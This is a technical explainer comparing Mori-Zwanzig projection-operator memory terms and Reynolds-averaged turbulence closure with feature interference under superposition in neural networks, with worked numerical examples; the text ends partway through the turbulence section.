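# Mori-Zwanzig memory terms and turbulence closure as models of feature interference in neural networks

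## What is a closure problem, and why might a network's features have one?

A closure problem arises when the equations for a few variables of a large system also depend on the variables left out. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, developed in statistical physics in the 1960s, rewrites those equations exactly, so that the left-out variables appear only through a memory term, which depends on the system's past, and a noise term. Turbulence modellers use a formula to approximate the effect of eddies too small to compute.

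Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. They describe the network by its features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". A network can store more features than it can keep separate, and the features then interfere with one another. At first sight, this interference looks like the effect of variables that have been left out, so the physicists' methods may apply to it.

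### Variables kept and variables left out

A pollen grain in a drop of water jitters because water molecules keep hitting it. An observer with a microscope can record the grain's position and velocity but cannot record the molecules. The grain's position and velocity are the resolved variables, the ones the description keeps, and everything about the molecules is unresolved. *Data-driven learning for the Mori–Zwanzig formalism* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which the description keeps the distance between two atoms of a protein in a solvent but omits the nearby water molecules on which that distance partly depends.

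A set of equations is closed when the variables it tracks, and nothing else, determine how they change. Two coupled quantities are enough to show how this fails:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx + ey.$$

The two equations together are closed, but if we keep only $x$, the first equation still depends on $y$. Replacing $y$ with a constant average would miss how $y$ responds to $x$ through the term $cx$, which makes its current value depend on earlier values of $x$. *Problem Reduction, Renormalization, and Memory* (Chorin and Stinis, 2006) lists among its main conclusions that averaging the equations of a time-dependent problem is not legitimate in general unless one also accounts for memory and noise. A closure is a model that supplies the effect of the omitted variables, either by rewriting the equations exactly or by making an educated guess.

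Whether a description closes also depends on the choice of variables. Lin and colleagues give the example of a quantity $\varphi$ that changes at the rate $-\varphi^2$. If only linear equations are allowed, each power of $\varphi$ counts as a separate variable. The equation for $\varphi$ then contains $\varphi^2$, the equation for $\varphi^2$ contains $\varphi^3$, and so on without end. But $1/\varphi$ changes at a rate of exactly 1, so the same system closes when it is described by that variable. This matters for neural networks because researchers choose or fit the variables they use to describe them.

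### Features in too few dimensions

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, its layers. After each step it holds a list of numbers, its activations, and one can treat a list of $m$ numbers as a vector in $m$-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector, and each layer adds something to it:

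$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, splits the update into two steps. First, an attention block brings in information from other tokens and adds its output to the vector. A feed-forward block then processes the sum and adds its own output. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the original input vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasizes.

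A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The usual model gives each feature a direction in activation space and a value that says how strongly the property is present. With $d$ features, the activation vector is

$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f$ is the list of feature values and the column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. This is a working assumption, and the word "feature" itself is slippery. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, could not settle on one definition that they trusted and considered three.

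Superposition occurs when a network has more features than dimensions ($d > m$). An $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept more of them in overlapping directions, because features that are seldom active together seldom interfere. The group suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", meaning that a real network is a compressed, slightly noisy copy of an imagined larger one in which every feature has its own dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi,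 Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which overlap counts as superposition only if a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

The garbling is what interference refers to. To read feature $i$ from the activation, the simplest method is to take the inner product of $h$ with the direction $w_i$. For directions of length 1 this gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

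The first term is the desired value. The sum is the interference from every other active feature, with each feature's contribution weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $w_i$.

Three features in a plane show all of this. Place three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, an arrangement that Elhage and Hume's trained networks do in fact produce. The inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$, so the readout of feature 1 is $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$, and likewise for the others. Networks commonly follow such a readout with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For feature values that are never negative, the results look like this:

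| Feature values | Raw readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely, and Shi and colleagues point out that this works whatever the feature's strength. When two are active at full strength, both readings drop by half. In the third row, the weaker feature disappears.

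The last row is a worse failure than the two above it because information is lost. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where nothing is active. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves $h$ unchanged, since a point in the plane has only two coordinates and can't preserve three independent values. In the second and third rows, the simple readout gets the values wrong, but a better decoder could recover them exactly, given that at most two features are active. Some interference therefore comes from the readout method and some from real loss of information, and a comparison with the unseen water molecules needs to specify which is meant.

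Choosing the angles more carefully does not reduce the overlap much. For $d$ unit feature vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs of different features total at least $d(d-m)/m$, a bound that Shi and colleagues derive from the rank of $W$. For three features in two dimensions the bound is 1.5, and the 120-degree arrangement attains it exactly.

### Dictionaries and virtual weights

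Experimenters know a toy network's features in advance, but researchers have to estimate those of a trained language model. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the large one. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximates the activation as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, for example, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) learn 16 features for every dimension of the activation and end up allowing 32 to be active at once.

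A transcoder is built the same way but trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does as well as what the activation contains. In both cases, the learned list of directions is called a dictionary, and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct is called the reconstruction residual.

Layers in a transformer read from and write to the residual stream, so no single weight joins a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one. Multiplying the weight matrices between them gives an effective connection, called the virtual weight. In the simplest case, it is the inner product of the earlier feature's write direction and the later feature's read direction. If these are $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the 120-degree arrangement, the virtual weight is $-\tfrac12$ whether or not the connection is useful to the network. Kaneko and colleagues compute a matrix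 of such weights between neighbouring layers and warn that it leaves out the biases and the rule that selects which features are active. Two features with a large virtual weight could therefore interact, but they may never do so on real inputs.

### The proposed comparison

In this comparison, a network's feature values are the resolved variables, like the position and velocity of the pollen grain. Depth corresponds to time, with each layer as one time step. Interference is the effect of something unresolved on the feature readings, like the effect of water molecules on the grain's motion. If the comparison holds, a reduced description of the network in terms of its features should need a closure, and one could ask whether that closure looks like a memory of earlier layers, noise, or a formula in the present feature values.

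A network's features have a closure problem only when their recorded values do not fully determine the network's state at a given layer. This can happen because the dictionary has a residual, because a researcher tracks a few dozen features and ignores thousands, or because the recorded values are corrupted readings of the true ones. In practice, all three happen. If the list of features were complete and exact, so that $h_l = Wf_l$ for every token, the feature values would determine the whole state at layer $l$, and the layer's own equation would give the state at layer $l+1$. The readouts would still contain interference, but it would be a known function of the listed features, so no memory term would be needed. The comparison with turbulence closure therefore depends on exactly what counts as unresolved, which the term "interference" alone does not specify.

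"Dynamics" here mainly means how activations change from layer to layer while a language model processes an input. This is the sense in which a network with fixed weights is literally a rule for getting from one state to the next, and in which virtual weights connect features. Activations also change from token to token, where there is direct evidence of something like memory. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that feature activations from earlier tokens account for part of the error that a standard sparse autoencoder leaves at the current token, and that the gain from using them shrinks as the tokens get farther apart. The weights change too, but only during training, and they are fixed by the time anyone uses the finished model.

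### Who has tried something like this

Physicists have been proposing for some time to bring coarse-graining, the systematic removal of fine detail, into interpretability. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of the idea. It proposes borrowing from renormalisation, which tracks how a physical theory changes as detail is discarded, and considers depth, context length and training as possible directions for the coarse-graining. A forum post, *Renormalization Redux*, makes a similar proposal for the tangled interactions between features, and a personal blog, *Fruit of Preterition*, works out a procedure for grouping a network's parts by how strongly they are coupled. Chorin and Stinis had already put renormalisation and the Mori-Zwanzig formalism in a common framework, so borrowing from one is fairly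 close to borrowing from the other.

As of early December 2026, however, nobody seems to have published a Mori-Zwanzig equation whose resolved variables are the features of a learned dictionary. Much of the work that combines the formalism with neural networks uses the networks to learn the memory terms of physical systems; *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (2026) lists several examples. *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (2022) treats a deep network as a dynamical system with layers as time steps, and gives conditions under which the network's memory fades with depth. But it tracks conditional expectations and probability densities through the layers, and does not address features in superposition.

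Chae (2026), in *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, comes nearer to a measurement. Chae posits one large-scale variable coupled to many hidden modes, eliminates the modes, and obtains an equation with a memory term. The strength of that memory at each delay follows from the modes' decay rates, which Chae extracts from the layers of the publicly available Pythia language models. Chae thus infers the memory from a spectrum using an assumed model, without directly observing one feature influence another after a delay. A later paper on the same kind of measurement, *Emergence of Memory-Dressed Collective Field Dynamics in Neural Systems* (2026), cautions that a temporary peak in the measured memory strength during training does not by itself establish that the system is approaching the true collective instability that the theory associates with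 such peaks.

Interpretability researchers have started to study the transition between layers without using the vocabulary of closure. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits linear maps that predict the residual stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one, to test whether a given feature passes through unchanged, and notes that the field rarely studies such operators. Kaneko and colleagues train the dictionary at each layer so that its active features predict the active features of the next, working backwards from the output. In closure terms, they choose variables whose present values come as close as possible to determining the next ones, much as switching from $\varphi$ to $1/\varphi$ closed the equation above. Across eight language models, this produced a closer correspondence between neighbouring layers than seven other methods did, though they concede that the measure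 overlaps with their training objective. Each layer's prediction uses only the features of the layer just before it, so it contains no memory term, and whatever those features fail to predict remains as error in the training loss.

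## How do projection operators turn missing variables into memory and noise?

Take two quantities that change in steps:

$$x(n+1) = 0.9\,x(n) + 0.2\,y(n), \qquad y(n+1) = 0.1\,x(n) + 0.5\,y(n).$$

Suppose an observer can record $x$ but not $y$. To get rid of $y$, solve its equation first. Each step halves $y$ and adds a tenth of the current $x$, so

$$y(n) = 0.5^n\,y(0) + 0.1\,\big[x(n-1) + 0.5\,x(n-2) + 0.25\,x(n-3) + \dots\big],$$

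where the sum runs back to $x(0)$. Putting this into the equation for $x$ gives

$$x(n+1) = \underbrace{0.9\,x(n)}_{\text{Markov}} + \underbrace{0.02\,x(n-1) + 0.01\,x(n-2) + 0.005\,x(n-3) + \dots}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{0.2 \cdot 0.5^n\, y(0)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The equation is still exact, and $y$ now appears only through its starting value. The Markov term depends only on the present $x$. The memory weights come from feedback through $y$. $x$ affects $y$ with strength 0.1, half of that effect survives each further step, and $y$ affects $x$ with strength 0.2. Lin and colleagues call this feedback an "echo" of the resolved variables. The noise term is deterministic and counts as noise only because the observer does not know $y(0)$.

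Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the next three values of $x$ are 0.9, 0.83 and 0.775. The Markov term alone gives $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for the third. Adding the memory term gives the exact value, $0.9 \times 0.83 + 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.775$. If $y$ starts at 1 instead of 0, the third value is 1.081, so over these few steps not knowing $y(0)$ causes a larger error than ignoring the memory. But the noise term halves at every step. After ten steps it is about $0.0002\,y(0)$, and the recorded values of $x$ already include the earlier effects of $y(0)$.

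These memory weights are not the only correct ones. The observer can work out the previous $y$ from two successive values of $x$, because $0.2\,y(n-1) = x(n) - 0.9\,x(n-1)$. Substituting that instead gives

$$x(n+1) = 1.4\,x(n) - 0.43\,x(n-1),$$

which is also exact from the second step on, has no noise and looks back only one step. Anyone who reports a "memory" from recorded data therefore has to say how they separated the terms. In the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, a projection operator settles this.

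### Linear equations for nonlinear systems

The elimination was easy because both equations were linear. Most systems that physicists care about are nonlinear, and the formalism gets around this by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. Let the full state $\Phi = (\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_N)$ change at the rate $R(\Phi)$, and let an observable $g$ be any function of the state, such as one coordinate, the square of a coordinate or the distance between two atoms. By the chain rule, $g$ changes at the rate

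$$Lg = \sum_i R_i(\Phi)\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial \Phi_i}.$$

$L$, called the Liouville operator, is linear even when $R$ is not, because the rate of change of a sum of two observables is the sum of their rates. For the equation $d\varphi/dt = -\varphi^2$ from the previous section, $L\varphi = -\varphi^2$ and $L\varphi^2 = -2\varphi^3$.

The value of an observable $g$ after a time $t$, as a function of the starting state, is $e^{tL}g$, just as $e^{at}$ solves the equation $dg/dt = ag$ for a number $a$. The operator $e^{tL}$, called the Koopman operator, lets us treat any deterministic system as linear, but we then have to follow infinitely many observables. We can divide these into a resolved part and an unresolved part and eliminate the unresolved part, as we did with $y$.

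### Mori's projection and Zwanzig's

A projection operator $P$ is a linear map that gives the same result whether applied once or twice. Here it keeps the part of any observable that the resolved variables can express, and $Q = 1 - P$ keeps the rest. In 1960 Zwanzig used such operators to split a probability distribution over states into a "relevant" part, which is enough to calculate the averages of interest, and an "irrelevant" remainder. In *Transport, Collective Motion, and Brownian Motion* (1965), Mori rewrote the equations of motion of the variables themselves, the form most later work uses.

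Mori's projection is linear regression. It requires a probability distribution over states, and angle brackets denote averages over it. With a single resolved variable $g$,

$$Pf = \frac{\langle f g\rangle}{\langle g^2\rangle}\, g,$$

which is the multiple of $g$ closest to $f$ in mean square. With several resolved variables, the matrix of their averaged products takes the place of $\langle g^2 \rangle$.

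The Zwanzig projection is a conditional expectation. It replaces $f$ with its average over all states that share the same values of the resolved variables, and the result can be any function of those variables, linear or nonlinear. In 2002, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman adapted this idea to computation in *Optimal prediction with memory*. They draw the unknown initial conditions from a probability distribution and use a projection to estimate how those conditions affect the few variables they compute.

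A four-variable system from *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction* shows the difference. In it, $\varphi_1$ changes at the rate $-\varphi_2 - \varphi_2\varphi_4^2$, where $\varphi_2$ is resolved and $\varphi_4$ is not. Under the system's equilibrium distribution, the average of $\varphi_4^2$ for a given $\varphi_2$ is $1/(1+\varphi_2^2)$, so Zwanzig's projection gives $-\varphi_2 - \varphi_2/(1+\varphi_2^2)$. Mori's projection has to be a fixed multiple of $\varphi_2$, which is about $-1.40\,\varphi_2$ here. At $\varphi_2 = 0.5$, Zwanzig's projection gives −0.90 and Mori's gives −0.70; at $\varphi_2 = 2$, they give −2.40 and −2.80.

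The probability distribution matters as well as the type of projection. The first calculation with $x$ and $y$ implicitly assumed that $x$ carries no information about $y$. Suppose instead that, across the starting states, $y$ averages $0.2x$ for a given $x$. Mori's projection then assigns that part of $y$ to the resolved side. The Markov coefficient rises from 0.9 to 0.94, and the first memory weight drops from 0.02 to 0.0024. If $y$ averages about $0.2247x$, the memory term vanishes altogether and only noise is left, although the observer still can't see $y$. (At that ratio, $x$ and the part of $y$ that goes with it shrink together by the same factor, 0.945, at every step.)

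Widder and Schilling (2026) make this point in general in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*. They regard the memory term as a coupling term that need not involve memory, and they construct projections onto "fast" and "slow" variables for which it is zero. *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations* (2026) derives several equations for the same observable from different projections, including Mori's, a conditional average at fixed position, and versions that also project on the velocity or the kinetic energy. All of these equations are exact, so the observable has no unique friction or memory.

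### The Dyson identity and the three terms

The derivation starts by splitting the rate of change of $g$ with $P + Q = 1$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, e^{tL} g = e^{tL} L g = e^{tL} P L g + e^{tL} Q L g.$$

The term with $P$ is a function of the resolved variables, evaluated at time $t$, so it is the Markov term. The term with $Q$ is harder to handle because $QLg$ starts out unresolved, but the full dynamics $e^{tL}$ soon mixes it with the resolved variables. We want to separate the part that returns to the resolved variables from the part that stays unresolved.

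For this we need a second, artificial dynamics, $e^{tQL}$, which projects away every resolved contribution as soon as it arises. Its name is the orthogonal dynamics. In the two-variable example it is simply $y$ halving at each step while $x$ stays at zero. To relate it to the real dynamics, run the two in succession, for times that add up to $t$, and differentiate with respect to the time $s$ given to the artificial one:

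$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big[e^{(t-s)L}\, e^{sQL}\Big] = e^{(t-s)L}\,(-L + QL)\,e^{sQL} = -\,e^{(t-s)L}\, P L\, e^{sQL}.$$

Integrating from $s = 0$ to $s = t$ gives the Dyson identity:

$$e^{tL} = e^{tQL} + \int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\, P L\, e^{sQL}\, ds.$$

The first term on the right covers whatever stays unresolved for the whole time $t$. The integral covers whatever stays unresolved for a time $s$, crosses into the resolved variables, and follows the full dynamics for the remaining $t - s$. Applying the identity to $QLg$, and writing $F(t) = e^{tQL}QLg$, gives the generalised Langevin equation:

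$$\frac{d}{dt}\, g(t) = \underbrace{e^{tL} P L g}_{\text{Markov}} + \underbrace{\int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\, P L F(s)\, ds}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{F(t)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The name comes from Paul Langevin's equation for a particle like the pollen grain in water, which has a friction force proportional to the velocity and a random force. With Mori's projection the likeness is close, because every term is linear:

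$$\frac{d}{dt}\, g(t) = M g(t) - \int_0^t K(s)\, g(t-s)\, ds + F(t).$$

Here $M$ is a constant matrix, and the memory kernel $K$ gives the weight of the past at each delay $s$. The minus sign is Mori's convention, so a positive kernel acts like friction. With Zwanzig's projection, the Markov and memory terms can both be nonlinear.

The orthogonal dynamics never leaves the unresolved part, so $PF(t) = 0$ at all times. In Mori's case, this means the noise is uncorrelated with the starting values of the resolved variables. Dropping the noise therefore leaves a closed equation for a prediction, and Lin and colleagues show that this prediction has the smallest mean squared error of any linear function of those starting values. It can still be far from what an individual system does, as the change from 0.775 to 1.081 showed.

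### Where the difficulty goes

The derivation is exact, so it doesn't reduce the work of solving the system. The noise depends on the initial state of every unresolved variable, and the kernel depends on how the noise evolves. Lin and colleagues point out that solving for the noise is as hard as solving the full system. There are exceptions, mostly for linear systems. For example, *The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators* (Fatkullin, 2025) includes an exact result for the projected dynamics of a system of harmonic oscillators.

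The orthogonal dynamics is also hard to compute with, because in general no physical system follows it. Simulating a pollen grain in water shows the ordinary evolution under $e^{tL}$, but it does not directly show how the molecules would evolve if a projection kept removing every contribution that could be expressed in terms of the grain's position and velocity.

The operator $e^{tQL}$ may not always exist. Widder and Schilling explain that the derivation is rigorous when $PL$ is bounded, which holds for Mori's projection onto a finite number of suitably well-behaved variables. Zwanzig's projection keeps every function of the resolved variables, which form an infinite-dimensional space, and $PL$ is then typically unbounded. In that case, they treat the Dyson identity as an equation that the orthogonal dynamics must satisfy, but nobody has yet proved that this equation has exactly one solution.

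Givon, Hald and Kupferman proved in 2005 that the orthogonal dynamics has weak solutions for stationary Hamiltonian systems, such as a gas in equilibrium. (A weak solution satisfies the equation only after averaging against smooth test functions.) Widder (2026), in *Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, extends the proof to a large class of systems that are neither stationary nor Hamiltonian, with a damped oscillator as the worked example. Whether the solutions are unique remains open. In a system that moves in discrete steps, like the one with $x$ and $y$, the Dyson identity becomes a finite sum and the orthogonal dynamics is repeated application of one operator. Questions of existence and uniqueness therefore do not arise for a network with a fixed number of layers.

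### Memory when no variable is missing

The equation $d\varphi/dt = -\varphi^2$ has only one variable, so an observer who records $\varphi$ knows the whole state. Zwanzig's projection leaves $-\varphi^2$ unchanged because it is already a function of $\varphi$, and the memory and noise terms are therefore both zero.

Mori's projection does something else. Suppose $\varphi$ starts between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Then $\langle\varphi^2\rangle = 1/3$ and $\langle\varphi^3\rangle = 1/4$, so the closest multiple of $\varphi$ to the true rate is $-0.75\varphi$. The difference, $0.75\varphi - \varphi^2$, goes into the noise term even though the observer could calculate it exactly. It also produces memory. Applying $L$ to it gives $2\varphi^3 - 0.75\varphi^2$, and the projection of that is

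$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac15 - 0.75 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac13}\,\varphi = 0.6375\,\varphi.$$

The memory term is therefore nonzero even though the observer already has $\varphi$ and has left out only nonlinear functions of it. The memory disappears if the observer replaces $\varphi$ with a better-chosen function of it. Lin and colleagues give the example $e^{-1/\varphi}$, which obeys a closed linear equation when it is the only resolved variable.

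A measured memory term can appear even when no variable is missing, if a linear equation is used to describe a nonlinear system. To distinguish the two cases, one can add squares, products or other functions of the recorded variables to the resolved set and see whether the memory shrinks. If the memory remains after every such addition, a hidden variable is the better explanation, though one can never try every function with a finite amount of data.

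### The fluctuation-dissipation relation

Friction alone would bring the pollen grain to rest. A grain in warm water never comes to rest, because at temperature $T$ its mean squared velocity along any direction stays at $k_BT/m$, where $m$ is its mass and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The random impacts must supply exactly the energy that friction removes, and this is no coincidence, since the same molecules cause both. For Mori's projection, the general form of this balance is

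$$K(s) = \frac{\langle F(s)\, F(0)\rangle}{\langle g^2\rangle},$$

again for one resolved variable. The memory kernel at delay $s$ is the correlation of the noise with itself at that delay, divided by the mean square of $g$.

The proof starts from the definition $K(s)g = -PLF(s)$, which Mori's formula for $P$ turns into $K(s) = -\langle (LF(s))\,g\rangle / \langle g^2\rangle$. If the distribution used for the averages is invariant, meaning that it stays the same as the dynamics moves individual states, then the average of $F(s)\,g$ has zero rate of change, so $\langle (LF(s))\,g\rangle = -\langle F(s)\,(Lg)\rangle$. Because $F(s)$ is uncorrelated with every resolved quantity, only the unresolved part of $Lg$, which is $F(0)$, contributes to this average, and therefore $K(s) = \langle F(s)\,F(0)\rangle / \langle g^2\rangle$.

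The construction depends on the invariant distribution. Textbooks usually get one from a Hamiltonian system in contact with a heat bath, but Lin and colleagues show that averaging over a long trajectory also works for systems far from equilibrium, provided the observables stay bounded. They tested this on the Lorenz '96 model, a chaotic system of 20 variables arranged in a ring, and recorded four of the variables. The kernels they extracted matched the correlations of the extracted noise. Under somewhat stronger conditions, which include time evolution that preserves averages of products, Widder and Schilling prove that the noise is stationary, meaning that its correlations depend only on the delay between two times. Modellers rely on that property when they replace the true noise with random numbers.

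*Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction* remarks that physicists take the relation for granted, but it fails easily. In the example with $\varphi$, the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is not invariant, since every positive value shrinks over time. The mean square of $0.75\varphi - \varphi^2$ is 0.0125, so the relation would predict $K(0) = 0.0375$, but the true value is −0.6375. The relation also fails in the two-variable system, where doubling the spread of $y(0)$ doubles the typical size of the noise but leaves the memory weights at 0.02, 0.01 and so on. Without an invariant distribution, one has to measure the noise and the memory separately.

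### When can one drop the memory?

Suppose the kernel dies away long before $g$ has changed much. Then $g(t-s)$ is nearly equal to $g(t)$ wherever $K(s)$ matters, and

$$\int_0^t K(s)\,g(t-s)\,ds \approx \Big(\int_0^\infty K(s)\,ds\Big)\, g(t).$$

The memory term has become ordinary friction, which depends only on the present. This requires scale separation, meaning that the unresolved variables must lose correlation with their past states much faster than the resolved variables change. The assumption is good for the pollen grain because the grain is much heavier than a water molecule. If the fluctuation-dissipation relation also holds, such a short kernel implies noise that is almost uncorrelated from one moment to the next, and the result is Langevin's original equation.

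The memory term's total weight has moved into the Markov term. Deleting the memory term instead would be a different and much worse approximation. In the two-variable system, the memory weights add up to 0.04, so the scale-separated equation is $x(n+1) = 0.94\,x(n)$. The exact system eventually shrinks by a factor of 0.945 per step, while the original Markov term alone gives 0.9. After fifty steps from $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the exact value is about 0.054, compared with 0.045 from the equation with 0.94 and 0.005 from the one with 0.9. Over the first three steps, however, 0.94 does slightly worse than 0.9 because it includes the whole memory before any has built up.

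Deleting the memory can also change what a system does qualitatively. Ameri, Dutt and Krovi (2026), in *Quantum simulation of non-Markovian dynamical systems*, consider

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \tfrac12 u + k\int_0^t e^{-(t-\tau)}\, u(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

With the Markov term alone, $u$ grows without limit. For any $k$ below $-\tfrac12$, the memory term overcomes this growth and $u$ decays. They also define memory strength as the ratio of the memory term to the rate at which the influence of the past decays under the Markov term, and call the memory short-term when this ratio is below 1. The analogous ratio for $x$ and $y$ is $0.04/0.1 = 0.4$.

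Physicists traditionally try to get scale separation by choosing slow variables, such as the position of a heavy particle or a density averaged over a large volume. The Mori-Zwanzig equation is exact for any choice of variables, but it provides no method for finding a good one. According to Lin and colleagues, researchers often make educated guesses based on their knowledge of the particular system. Sometimes no slow variables are available. In the four-variable example from *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, the resolved and unresolved variables have exactly the same time scale, so the memory term can't be dropped.

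### Approximating the memory

The simplest approximation is to keep only recent history. In the example with $x$ and $y$, keeping only the weight 0.02 gives 0.765 for the third value, while the true value is 0.775. Errors build up later because half of the total memory weight is missing.

A related approximation keeps the delay but replaces the orthogonal dynamics with the real dynamics, which is reasonable if the two have not had time to diverge. The kernel can then be computed from a simulation of the full system. *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction* uses a kernel of this kind, obtained by averaging the product of a variable's rates of change at two different times over many starting states. Most of the work goes into finding these memory functions, and the paper describes solving a specific problem after that as "plain sailing".

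The t-model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the memory hardly fades at all. It takes the integrand of the memory term at $s = 0$ and uses it for the whole interval from 0 to $t$, which gives

$$\int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\,PL\,F(s)\,ds \;\approx\; t\; e^{tL}\, P L\, Q L g.$$

This needs neither the orthogonal dynamics nor a record of the past, only the present resolved variables and the time elapsed since the start. For $x$ and $y$, the corresponding rule is $x(n+1) = (0.9 + 0.02n)\,x(n)$:

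| Rule for the next value of $x$ | Third value | Fiftieth value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equation | 0.775 | 0.054 |
| Markov term alone | 0.729 | 0.005 |
| Markov term and one memory weight | 0.765 | 0.017 |
| All memory moved into the present | 0.831 | 0.045 |
| t-model | 0.778 | about 4.6 million |

The t-model is the most accurate of the four approximations at the third step but badly wrong by the fiftieth. From the seventh step on, its multiplier is greater than 1, and it keeps growing even though the true memory stopped growing long before. This example is unfavorable to the t-model because the memory reinforces $x$. When the fluctuation-dissipation relation holds, $K(0)$ cannot be negative, so the t-model adds damping and its error does not cause this kind of runaway growth. That makes it more usable in some Mori-Zwanzig models of turbulence.

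If the kernel is an exponential, there is an exact way to avoid storing the past. Ameri and colleagues define an extra variable $m(t) = \int_0^t e^{-\gamma(t-\tau)}u(\tau)\,d\tau$, which obeys the ordinary equation $dm/dt = u - \gamma m$. A kernel that is a sum of several exponentials needs one such variable for each, and they handle slowly decaying power-law kernels by approximating them with sums of this kind. The procedure reverses the elimination that began with $x$ and $y$. There the weights halve at each step, so a single extra variable is enough, with

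$$m(n+1) = 0.5\,m(n) + x(n), \qquad x(n+1) = 0.9\,x(n) + 0.02\,m(n).$$

If $y$ starts at zero, $m$ is $10y$. But the observer could not have learned from the kernel alone that the true variable was $y$ rather than $10y$, because only the product of the two couplings, $0.1 \times 0.2$, affects the weights.

When theory suggests no form for the kernel, one can fit it to recorded trajectories. Lin and colleagues did this for the Lorenz '96 model and found that the kernels fell to zero after a finite delay, so a limited stretch of history was enough. But the kernels were too irregular for a simple formula, and they lasted longer than the system's Lyapunov time of about 0.62, the time in which a small error in the starting state grows by a factor of about 2.7.

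## How does turbulence modelling close its averaged equations?

Turbulence modellers usually average the equations of fluid flow, isolate the term that the average flow does not determine, and replace it with a formula, rather than trying to work out exact memory and noise terms.

### Averaging the Navier-Stokes equation

The velocity and pressure of water, or of air at ordinary wind speeds, obey the Navier-Stokes equation:

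$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t} + u_j \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} + \nu \nabla^2 u_i, \qquad \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_j} = 0.$$

Here $u_i$ is the velocity in direction $i$, $p$ the pressure, $\rho$ the density and $\nu$ the viscosity. An index repeated within a term means a sum over the three directions. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side contains the pressure and internal friction forces. The second equation means the fluid does not compress.

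In 1895 Osborne Reynolds split the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, $u_i = U_i + u_i'$. The mean $U_i = \langle u_i \rangle$ is an average over many repetitions of the same flow, so $\langle u_i' \rangle = 0$. When we average the equation term by term, the time derivative becomes $\partial U_i/\partial t$, the pressure term keeps its form but contains the mean pressure, and the friction term becomes $\nu\nabla^2 U_i$. All three terms are linear, so their fluctuating parts average to zero.

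The remaining term multiplies the velocity by itself. Because the fluid does not compress, this term equals $\partial(u_i u_j)/\partial x_j$, and the average of the product is

$$\langle u_i u_j \rangle = U_i U_j + U_i \langle u_j' \rangle + U_j \langle u_i' \rangle + \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle = U_i U_j + \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle.$$

The mean flow therefore obeys

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial t} + U_j \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial \langle p\rangle}{\partial x_i} + \nu \nabla^2 U_i - \frac{\partial \langle u_i' u_j' \rangle}{\partial x_j}.$$

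This is the original equation with one extra term, which contains the Reynolds stress $\langle u_i' u_j' \rangle$. (Some authors include a factor of $-\rho$ in the definition.)

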